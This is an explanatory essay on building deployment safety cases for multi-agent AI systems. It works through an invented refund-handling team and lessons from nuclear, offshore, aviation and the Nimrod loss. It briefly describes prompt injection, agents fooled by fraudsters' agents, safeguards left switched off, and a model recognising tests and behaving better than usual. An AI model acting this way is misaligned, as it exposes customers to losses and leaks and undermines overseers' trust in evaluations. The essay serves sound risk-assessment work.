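# What evidence should justify putting a multi-agent AI system into production

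## What is being deployed and what has to be shown

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages, delegate work to one another or share resources. Companies have started to connect these systems to customer records, payment systems and other infrastructure, where a mistake can lose people money or expose their private information. Before a company puts such a system into production, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. A deployment case is a better basis for that decision than a good demonstration. It is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to run in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power and rail have long used such arguments, called safety cases, but there is no settled practice yet for teams of AI agents.

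### Agents, harnesses and sandboxes

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool (a database query, say, or a payment command), observes the result, and repeats until it finishes the job or something stops it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) does not count software without this loop as an agent. The report, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, also cautions that words like "plan" describe a pattern in the model's output and do not imply anything humanlike underneath.

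The harness is the software around the model. It turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back, and can hold an action until a person approves it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes the model as a finite object with fixed weights that does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. The harness connects the model to a general-purpose computer, and together they can do vastly more than the model alone. An evaluator therefore learns very little about a system from the name of its model. For example, giving a model a company's payment credentials instead of a calculator produces a different system, one that can lose the company's money.

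A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. If an agent writes and runs a program that nobody anticipated, the sandbox should still keep that program away from the open internet or another agent's files.

### How a lead agent runs a team

Two agents form a system as soon as one can affect the other's actions or information, even if they never converse. Reid and colleagues count a shared folder as a link, since one agent can write a file there that another later reads and acts on. The agents can also have the same design. A company can run many copies of one model with the same instructions, and each copy has its own context, meaning the text it has received so far.

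In one common arrangement, a lead agent splits up the work and helper agents carry it out. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a system like this for answering research questions. The lead plans its approach and saves the plan to memory, because the model drops older text once its context grows too long. It then creates helpers and gives each one an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and boundaries for the task. The helpers search in parallel and report back, and the lead decides whether it has enough information or needs another round. Early on, vague instructions caused problems. When the lead told its helpers only to research the semiconductor shortage, one explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

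Teams have since grown much larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. A single gateway connected the sandboxes to the model, to a shared code repository and to a shared database, where agents claimed tasks and left notes. An automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions offline.

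That is decent evidence that a very large team can do useful work inside tight boundaries, but it is much weaker evidence about customer service. Martin calls the run a toy experiment. It also had a major advantage because a computer checks every step of the proof and rejects wrong ones, while a payment system will process a wrong refund the same way as a correct one.

### What changes in production

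"Production" means that the system serves real users, holds real permissions and runs for long stretches without a person watching each step. Real users send requests that no tester thought of, and hostile users may try prompt injection, which is planting text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. When the system holds real permissions, a bad output can result in a payment being made or information being disclosed.

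Long runs make errors and updates harder to handle. Anthropic reports that errors compound, since one failed step can send an agent down an entirely different path, and that restarting is expensive and frustrates users. Updates also arrive while agents are halfway through their tasks, so Anthropic keeps both versions running while it gradually moves traffic from the old one to the new one. This is sensible engineering, but it means the company has two systems in service at once and may have tested only one of them thoroughly.

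Most companies have so far given their agents limited autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had deployed systems, and interviewed 20 teams in depth. According to the summary of their results in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of production agents took at most ten steps before a human had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents outside coding. The customer-facing systems they saw had narrow tasks and often only one active agent at a time.

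The refund team, an invented deployment, goes well beyond this. It has 50 agents (one lead and 49 helpers), all running on one base model. They handle 10,000 refund requests a day, around the clock, taking about 20 actions on each. They may pay out up to $500 per request and can read the customer database.

The team therefore takes about 200,000 actions a day, or more than two every second. If a human stepped in after every ten actions, that would mean 20,000 interventions a day. If every request ended in the maximum payment, the team would pay out $5 million a day.

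### What a deployment case contains

A deployment case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. The claims are about what will be true once the system is running. The evidence is whatever the company has measured, tested, proved or observed. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claims, and it's the part people most often leave out.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the established definition of a safety case, which requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case therefore covers one configuration in one setting. For the refund team, the configuration includes the model version, the instructions to the lead and the helpers, the tools, the permissions and the monitoring. Anthropic found that minor changes to a lead agent can unpredictably alter how its helpers behave, so even rewording an instruction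 to the lead puts earlier test results in doubt. This is one reason engineers in safety-critical industries keep a safety case up to date until the system is retired.

Suppose the company wants to establish two claims about the refund team:

- **Claim A:** at most 1 request in 1,000 ends in a wrongful refund.
- **Claim B:** customer data reaches an outsider at most once a year on average.

At 10,000 requests a day, Claim A permits ten wrongful refunds a day, or 3,650 a year, which would cost about $1.8 million if each were for the $500 maximum. Claim B is far stricter because it permits an average of only one leak a year, or one in every 3.65 million requests. If leaks occurred independently at exactly that rate, about 37% of years would have none and about 26% would have two or more.

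Both claims have gaps. A team that refused every request would satisfy Claim A, since wrongful refusals don't count against it. Claim B counts leaks regardless of size, so leaking one customer's address counts the same as leaking the whole database. A full case would need further claims to cover these gaps. It would also need to define a "wrongful" payment, most naturally as one that the company's written refund policy does not allow.

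Testing cannot set the thresholds. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) separates risk analysis, which covers what can be measured about a failure's likelihood and impact, from risk evaluation, which is the judgment of whether the risk is acceptable. Tests can show that the refund team makes one wrongful payment in 2,000 requests. The company has to decide whether one in 1,000 would be tolerable, and it should record who made that decision.

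A benchmark score can't replace any of this, because it measures performance on a fixed set of tasks chosen for comparing systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists benchmarking as one kind of evidence among several, alongside behavioural testing, expert judgement and explanations of a model's inner workings. If the refund team's model scored 99.9% on a customer-service benchmark, that would not establish Claim A, even though the figures look the same. The benchmark's customers and tools differ from the company's, and it probably tested one agent instead of fifty. Someone would have to argue that the result still applies despite each of those differences.

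A company can use a checklist to confirm that it has logging, an approval step and a spending limit, but not to establish whether these are enough. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues decline to prescribe a set of controls, roughly because the same failure can justify very different controls in different deployments. A checklist is still useful for catching omissions.

A fair objection is that conventional risk assessment expects a full list of what a system will do, and nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never leave the experimental stage because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. The usual response is to restrict what the agents can do until a conventional assessment fits. A deployment case can allow agents more freedom because it can bound the outcomes that matter without predicting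 every action. The difficulty remains, though, and for a system with very broad powers there may be no convincing case.

### Why approving each agent does not approve the group

Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Examining the lead and a helper separately is therefore not enough, even in principle, to justify approving the team.

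Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the point with a tiny model. Each agent starts with some capabilities, and rules state which capabilities together unlock a further one. The closure of a set, written cl, is everything an agent can eventually reach by applying the rules again and again. Suppose the company splits the refund team's powers, so that one helper can read customer records but cannot contact outsiders, while another can send messages outside but cannot open the records. A single rule matters: reading and sending together make a leak possible. Then

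cl({read}) = {read}

cl({send}) = {send}

cl({read, send}) = {read, send, leak}

Each helper passes its own inspection because the leak is possible only when the two are connected. Neither has to break a rule or malfunction for it to happen, so a better inspection of either one alone would still find nothing.

Spera acknowledges that this is simple and that security researchers have studied how privileges combine for decades. In 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from public benchmarks, Spera found at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. The figure measures how common this precondition for harm is, but not how often real teams cause harm this way.

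The theorem still allows a company to approve a group of agents. If the company can list every capability and every rule, it can compute the closure for the whole team and check whether it contains a leak, and Spera gives a fast algorithm for doing so. Making the list is hard because an agent that writes and runs its own programs can acquire abilities that nobody listed. Franco and Gershenson reach the same negative conclusion about combining safe agents in a model where agents run arbitrary programs.

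A separate worry is that all 50 agents in the refund team run on one base model, so a weakness in one is probably shared by all, and approving 49 identical helpers provides little more assurance than approving one. Some behaviour also appears only when agents interact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results for the group. The evidence in a deployment case therefore has to come largely from the assembled team.

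### How far the deployer's authority reaches

A company can test the full team of agents only if it can assemble that team, and that depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers on that basis. The least governance that any two interacting agents have in common determines the tier.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | What the deployer can test | What the deployer can undo |
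|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | The whole system, in a sandbox | Changes anywhere in the system, given working rollback |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, under shared rules | Its own agents, plus the others if they agree to joint tests | Its own side; the rest takes cooperation, contracts or courts |
| Open environment | Nobody governs the whole | Its own agents against guesses about strangers | Its own side only |

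The deployer can promise less at each step down the table. Under singular governance, it can make claims about the behaviour of the whole system because it can inspect, test and stop every part. Under federated governance, its claims depend on other organisations following the rules. In an open environment, it does not know who its system is dealing with or what they want, and its tests become outdated as the population of outside agents changes. About all it can firmly promise is what its own system will refuse to do, no matter who asks.

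The refund team is no longer under singular governance once a customer sends an AI agent or an AI browser to argue for a refund, because the company does not govern that agent. Reid and colleagues warn against classifying such a system as singular just because one company runs all 50 of the team's agents. The arrangement is federated if the customer has logged in, accepted terms of use and can be relied on to keep them. It is open if anyone can write in through a public channel, and Reid and colleagues list refund disputes among their examples of open environments.

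This directly affects Claim A. Suppose the team wrongly pays 1 in 2,000 honest requests but 1 in 20 requests from skilled fraudsters' agents. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, the overall rate of wrong payments is 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.05, which is just under 1 in 1,000, and the claim holds. If the fraudulent share rises to 2%, the rate becomes about 1.5 in 1,000 and the claim fails, although nothing inside the refund team has changed. Since the company cannot promise how many fraudsters will turn up, it can instead state the fraudulent share up to which Claim A holds and commit to monitoring whether the real share exceeds it.

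Claim B depends on outsiders in a different way. The company cannot recall data once an outsider's agent has it, so a quick repair does not help the customer whose data was leaked. The safeguards behind the claim have to work before the data leaves, in the part of the system the company controls, and against someone who is trying to get the data out.

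## How other industries justify putting a system into service

Companies that run reactors, oil platforms and railways have had to justify dangerous systems to sceptical outsiders for decades. In Britain they mostly do so with a safety case. Civil aviation relies more on detailed standards, and developers of self-driving cars have borrowed from both. Safety cases have plausibly made oil platforms safer, but the people responsible for one approved an aircraft that later caught fire and exploded in mid-air.

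### From a top claim to the evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Each claim, or "goal", sits in a rectangle, with arrows leading down to the claims that support it and eventually to evidence. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, gives a six-step method for building the diagram. Engineers state a goal, define its terms and setting, choose a strategy for supporting it, and record what that strategy depends on. They then either break the goal into smaller ones and repeat the process for each, or cite evidence that settles it directly.

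Suppose the refund company wants to show that its agents respect the $500 limit. A first attempt might look like this:

| Element | Shape | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | Rectangle | The refund team pays no more than $500 on any one request |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A "request" is one case number in the company's records |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Show that every payment meets a limit the agents cannot change |
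| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The agents can pay people only through the payment service |
| Sub-goal 1 | Rectangle | The payment service rejects any payment over $500 |
| Sub-goal 2 | Rectangle | No agent can change that limit |
| Evidence | Circles | Test results for sub-goal 1; the list of permissions for sub-goal 2 |

This argument does not rule out two helpers each paying $400 on the same request. The payment service would accept both payments, since neither exceeds $500, and the customer would receive $800.

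That is a defeater, a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. The test results are accurate and both sub-goals are true, but the top goal doesn't follow from them, because the limit applies to each payment while the claim is about each request. In GSN, a reviewer draws a dashed arrow from the objection to the part of the argument it challenges, and crosses out that part if the objection succeeds. Here the reviewer would cross out the strategy, which is the step from the sub-goals to the top goal. SCSC warns that reviewers easily attack sound evidence when the fault is in what the author inferred from it.

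The company could fix this by having the payment service keep a running total for each request. It would then need to test what happens when two helpers pay at the same instant. Even if that works, a customer might submit one purchase under two case numbers and collect $500 on each. The company could try to stop this too, or it could decide that the trick is rare enough to tolerate. The trick would then be part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. The case should state how large the company thinks that risk is and who accepted it.

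Diagramming an argument mainly helps readers see where to object. As SCSC itself points out, a neat diagram doesn't make the argument true.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The company can use a threshold such as Claim A (at most 1 wrongful refund in 1,000 requests) to decide when the refund team is too unreliable to run, but not whether to keep improving a team that already meets it. British safety law covers this case by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

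The legal test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't.

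ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the refund team makes five wrongful refunds a day, half of what Claim A permits. At $500 each, they cost $912,500 a year, and a second check that halved them would save about $456,000. If the check cost $300,000 a year, the company should buy it under either test. If it cost $600,000, an ordinary analysis would reject it, but ALARP might still require it, because the cost is only moderately higher than the benefit. If it cost $20 million, the company could reasonably decline it even under ALARP.

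ALARP was developed for risks of injury and death, and a company that risks only its own money can decide for itself how much to spend on reducing that risk. The principle fits Claim B (at most one leak of customer data a year on average) much better, because a leak harms customers while the company pays for the precautions.

Inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) usually decide whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) by comparing a company's precautions with established good practice. If a new technology has no established practice of its own, they expect the company to follow whatever practice does apply and then work out from first principles what more it could do. Multi-agent systems mostly fall into this category, so pointing to what other companies do is a weak defence. HSE also accepts that accidents will sometimes happen even when a risk is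 ALARP, because only stopping the activity would remove the risk completely.

### Piper Alpha and the spread of safety cases

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). The reasoning was that fixed rules fall behind when technology changes quickly, so a regulator should set goals and let the company that builds or runs a plant work out how to meet them.

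A British nuclear site licence still broadly requires the operator to justify safety at each stage of the plant's life, run the plant within limits that follow from the justification, and review all of this, normally every ten years. The operating limits are worth copying. For the refund team, one limit would be the highest share of fraudulent requests at which Claim A still holds, and the company should decide in advance what it will do when the real share exceeds that limit.

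The offshore oil industry changed after gas exploded on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988. The gas escaped when workers started a pump without knowing that the previous shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The fires killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two men on a rescue vessel, according to FABIG's *Piper Alpha Platform, North Sea, UK*. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990. The following year, the government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

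New regulations in 1992 made the safety case central to offshore safety regulation. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains that each operator had to submit a case for every installation, showing that it had adequate systems for managing safety and had reduced the risks of major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995, nobody could legally operate an installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its case. British railways also adopted safety cases after fatal accidents in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing followed after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

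### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Civil aviation takes a more prescriptive approach to software. Its main standard, DO-178C (2011), assigns software a level based on how bad a failure could be, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives and level D software 26. Developers must, for instance, trace requirements down to code and review the results, and assessors check that they do.

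Some objectives are exact. Suppose a program opens a valve only if the pressure is high and the engine is running. At level A, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change the decision. A developer therefore knows what to produce, and two assessors should reach similar conclusions about it. The drawback is that the standard mostly doesn't state why meeting all 71 objectives makes an aircraft acceptably safe.

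It also addresses only whether the software meets its requirements, leaving the safety of those requirements to other standards. MCAS, a flight-control function, contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, attributes the function's flaws to its conception and design. As far as he could tell, the software did what its requirements specified. The refund team could fail in the same way by correctly applying a refund policy that has a loophole.

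Testing is also only a fraction of the evidence in aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its risks throughout development, not merely because it flew safely in tests. The refund company would struggle to make this argument, because it probably bought its base model and knows little about the decisions that went into training it.

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, since they contain trained models and operate among strangers on public roads. The UL 4600 standard, first published in 2020, again relies on a safety case. It lists the topics a developer must address and calls for independent assessment, but sets no required mileage or maximum crash rate. It also calls for developers to attach measurements to their claims and keep taking those measurements once the cars are in service. If a developer claims that its cars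 rarely brake hard for no reason, and they start doing so every day, the developer needs to revisit the claim even if nobody has been hurt.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published an account of its safety approach in 2023. Its top-level claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo divides hazards into three groups: those from the vehicle's architecture, such as a failed sensor; those from its driving behaviour; and those from running the service, such as a car that stops where passengers cannot safely get out. Driving behaviour is the group most relevant to agents, because a car can drive badly even when every part is working. The account explains the method and the structure of the argument but does not include all the evidence, so an outsider can judge whether Waymo is checking the right things but cannot confirm its findings.

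### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. The flaw was decades old, and the aircraft's manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence should have caught it in the safety case they had recently completed.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. One of them was Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, which the ministry's project team then classified as "Tolerable" without a sound basis. QinetiQ,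 the independent adviser, signed off on the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

The fatal hazard was on the list, but people failed to deal with it, largely because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying and treated the safety case as paperwork. The refund company could easily think the same way after a six-month pilot without trouble. Such a pilot would provide real evidence about common failures, but very little about a rare one that needs an unusual combination of events.

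Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the engineers and aircrew who worked with the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Similar failings had emerged at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where witnesses described auditors who followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good.

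Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The review recommended that they be short and easy to understand, that organisations write them in-house, and that front-line staff have a major role. For the refund team, the front-line staff are the people who handle disputed refunds today, who know which tricks customers try. The review also proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind authors that their job is to manage risk and not to assume safety. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the ministry considered and rejected the new name.

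### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases in general invite confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. In the refund example, an author who wanted the $500 limit to hold would test the payment service, find that it works, and stop there. Leveson wants engineers to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

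One reply is that the alternatives are no better. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes* (2014), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft wouldn't suffer from the same bias "in spades". This seems right, because anyone who wants approval has a motive to find favourable evidence, whether it goes into an argument or a list of objectives. But showing that the alternatives share the problem hardly defends safety cases.

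Independent review is a more substantial answer. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* stresses that the British and Australian offshore systems depend on a regulator that rigorously challenges each safety case. Early records from HSE, the British regulator, suggest that it did so. By March 1995 its assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before HSE would accept a case, and another 575 that might have blocked acceptance. As a result, operators installed new equipment and improved the fire protection on escape routes.

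But the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, and it made no difference. A reviewer needs the time to read the case, the skill to find its faults, and the power to say no. HSE had that power by law. As things stand, the refund company would probably have to give a reviewer that power voluntarily, and the reviewer would have to use it against colleagues who want to launch.

People who write an assurance case can also record objections to it themselves. SCSC added its notation for challenges and defeated claims in 2021. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby go further in Assurance 2.0, an approach they proposed in 2020. They want writers to search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the case), record how they resolved each one, and continue until no remaining doubt they know of would change the decision.

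Assurance 2.0 also assesses evidence by how well it distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose a sound refund team would pass a test 99% of the time, but an unsound team would pass it 90% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should be only about 52% confident that the team is sound after it passes (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90)). If an unsound team would pass just 1% of the time, a pass should make them 99% confident. An author looking for reassurance will probably collect many tests that an unsound team would also be likely to pass.

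None of this eliminates the bias, because authors can fill a list of defeaters with ones that are easy to rebut. It helps to have someone else write part of the list, preferably someone who gains from finding a defeater that the authors can't rebut.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Accident data are too poor to settle the argument. The most concrete figures come from HSE's interim evaluation, which examined 13 offshore installations whose safety cases contained enough numbers to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. Across all 13, the expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or about 70%.

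These are predictions, based on calculations by the operators' own staff and contractors. Three older platforms accounted for 82% of the fall. HSE also says the regulations were probably not the only cause, since companies were responding to Piper Alpha itself, other new laws and commercial pressure. In a survey of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while most of the rest mainly credited Cullen's report. Complying cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, and many managers complained about bureaucracy.

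Leveson, however, has claimed that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that Leveson gives no source and that the published North Sea data do not support the claim. Wilkinson is not neutral, having spent ten years at HSE regulating offshore oil and helping to develop the safety case system. Both agree, though, that there have been few rigorous studies. Major disasters are rare, and nobody can observe the ones that a safety case prevented.

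Habli and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, not because conclusive evidence shows that they work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins had earlier said the same of most safety activities. Safety cases probably help when someone competent challenges them. There is reasonable evidence that writing one makes companies examine their hazards more carefully, but only weak evidence about how many lives this saves.

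### What carries over to agents

The refund company can use almost the same form of argument as an oil company. It can state a claim, define its setting, look for defeaters and record the residual risk. It also has a decent reason to prefer a safety case to a fixed set of rules. Leveson compared safety cases with the US Navy's approach to nuclear submarines, and Wilkinson replied that detailed rules suit a fleet of similar vessels under one organisation, whereas oil platforms differ widely in design, equipment and ownership. Teams of agents are more like the platforms, since each company connects its own tools and data.

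The evidence in traditional safety cases depends on features of machinery that agents mostly lack. Habli and colleagues note that established engineering standards assume a high degree of control over a system and its environment.

A stable design is one of those features. A platform's steel legs change little from month to month, so last month's inspection still counts. The refund team's test results may no longer apply after a model update or a reworded instruction. Tracing the effect of a change is hard even for conventional equipment. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* reports that many safety engineers struggle because they lack a methodical way to tell which parts of a safety argument a change affects. With a language model, a small edit might affect nearly every part of the argument.

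Engineers have also investigated fires, leaks and metal fatigue in machinery for generations, so they can assume with some justification that their list of hazards is nearly complete. Nobody has comparable experience with 50 agents that delegate work to one another, and a hazard missing from the list will not get even the inadequate attention that H73 got.

Engineers can also look up failure rates, such as how often a type of valve sticks, and combine the figures for several parts. If two independent safeguards each miss 1 failure in 100, both will miss the same failure about once in 10,000. Nuclear engineers adjust this figure for common-cause failures, in which one fault defeats both safeguards. If 10% of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause, the joint rate is about 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)², or roughly 1 in 925, which is almost eleven times as high. Because the refund team's agents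 all run on one base model, the portion with a shared cause could be far above 10% for a helper and the agent that checks its work, and no handbook gives the figure.

Finally, the established methods work on a timescale of years. The Nimrod safety case took four years to produce, and a nuclear operator may go ten years between major reviews. A refund team that waited four years for approval would be running on an outdated model by then. To keep its deployment case current, a company will have to redo much of the evidence every few months, and probably automate a good part of that work.

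These problems are much less severe for the ordinary software around the agents. The payment service has a written specification, it changes only when someone changes it, and engineers can check its $500 limit with ordinary tests. The company can therefore make a stronger case for a claim that depends on the payment service than for one that depends on the good judgment of 50 copies of a language model.

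## What has been proposed for AI agents

Safety cases for AI began with narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Researchers extended them to general-purpose models because they feared a very capable model might help someone build a weapon, or might itself act against its developer. Proposals for teams of agents doing routine work came later. The refund company can now draw on at least eight proposals and official frameworks. They differ widely in what they accept as evidence, and none fits the company's situation exactly.

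### Safety cases for frontier models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out one of the two versions of the AI safety case that most later work builds on. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Frontier AI means general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. The developer writes the case and an independent party reviews it. The decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator, then treats the system as unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

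The sample case concerns a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the model's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million per year. The evidence would include a survey of possible risks, expert opinion on which abilities would be dangerous, tests for those abilities, and a report from outside red-teamers, who deliberately search for failures. The case also allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

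Nobody could confirm a figure like 1 in 10 million a year by watching the system run. The number is a target for the argument, and Buhl and colleagues don't claim that a case like their sample would be sound. The expiry rule would be more useful to the refund company. Its case could, for example, expire when the vendor replaces the base model or when a helper gets a new tool.

### Inability, safeguards and trust

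Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue that a system cannot cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the system would not use its abilities to cause it.

An inability argument needs tests that the model fails even when testers try hard to help it succeed. This argument was the natural choice in 2024, but it gets weaker as models improve. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote about its strongest internal model that the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The argument cannot support Claim A (at most 1 wrongful refund in 1,000 requests), because any agent that can pay a correct refund can also pay a wrong one.

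A safeguards argument needs evidence that the controls work against an agent or user trying to get past them, and that they are switched on everywhere. Anthropic has filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, those filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. When Anthropic eventually noticed the gap, it retroactively worsened its rating of that risk, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The refund company could make the same mistake if it filtered the messages its helpers send to customers but forgot about a test account that can also send email.

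A trust argument relies on how the model behaves in tests, on what researchers can see of its inner workings, and on experience with similar models. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, which would undermine the argument. Trust in a model's intentions is also not enough for the refund team, because a well-meaning agent can still misread a receipt or fall for a prompt injection.

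The company will probably need different arguments for its two claims. For Claim B (at most one leak of customer data a year on average), it can rely on safeguards, because software outside the agents can block messages to outsiders. No such software can determine whether a customer deserved a $200 refund, so Claim A has to rest mostly on measurements of how well the agents judge.

### Arguments about the whole system

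Buhl and colleagues wrote for companies that train models, and they exclude companies that build products on top. Habli and colleagues try to join the two in the BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. They point out that a general-purpose model does no harm on its own. Harm requires a setting, such as a person with bad intentions or a connection to a payment system. Their case therefore has four sub-arguments:

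- **Ethics:** the company has weighed safety against other values, such as fairness, and the people affected or their representatives can accept the trade-offs.
- **System:** the company has identified the hazards of the whole system and controls them, for instance with monitoring, backup components and human oversight.
- **Purpose-specific models:** any model trained for a single job has suitable training and test data.
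- **General-purpose models:** evaluations, independent audits and red-teaming support the claims about the base model.

A team could satisfy Claim A by refusing every refund. The ethics argument would catch this fault, because customers with valid complaints would object if asked. The company would need the third sub-argument only if it had trained a separate model, say to flag likely fraud. Most of the remaining work would fall under the system argument. The interactions among the 50 agents also belong there, although Habli and colleagues do not give interactions their own sub-argument.

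In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Sung Une Lee and colleagues at Data61, an Australian government research body, classify claims, arguments and seven families of evidence, ranging from experiments to formal proof. They combine these into four reusable patterns. One is for abilities that testers discover only after training, one for systems that keep changing, and one for deciding whether a risk falls below a threshold. The fourth is for tasks without a reliable answer key, where the developer compares the AI with whatever it replaces.

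This kind of comparison would appeal to the refund company. Suppose its human staff wrongly pay 1 request in 500 and the agents 1 in 2,000. At 10,000 requests a day, the agents would cut wrongful refunds from 20 a day to 5. Lee and colleagues caution that the baseline was often never certified either. Another problem is that a trick that fools one helper will probably fool all 49, whereas different employees make different mistakes, and fraudsters can share the trick.

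### Cases that update themselves

The refund company may not control when its case goes out of date, because the vendor can update the base model without notice. Lee and colleagues propose linking each claim in the case to live measurements. Software they call a builder would update the case after every design change or round of testing. A government body or accredited third party would use a validator to check that the case is complete and its evidence is authentic. A registry would store the approved versions so that auditors can trace what changed.

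This would work fairly well for Claim A. The company could check a sample of refunds every day, and the case would show within days if the error rate had doubled. It would work badly for Claim B because leaks are rare. A team that leaked data four times a year on average, four times the permitted rate, would have no leaks in about 72% of months, so the display would usually stay green even though the claim was false. Live measurements also can't reveal a hazard that nobody thought to measure, so someone still has to reread the argument after a big change.

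### The charge of borrowing only the name

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, writing in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers and developers have taken the term "safety case" from safety engineering without much of its method. Their main objection is that AI safety cases start too late. Engineers start a safety case when they start the design, and use it to change the design, while the AI versions mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. They also criticise a published template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no new cyberattack risk, with no argument to connect them.

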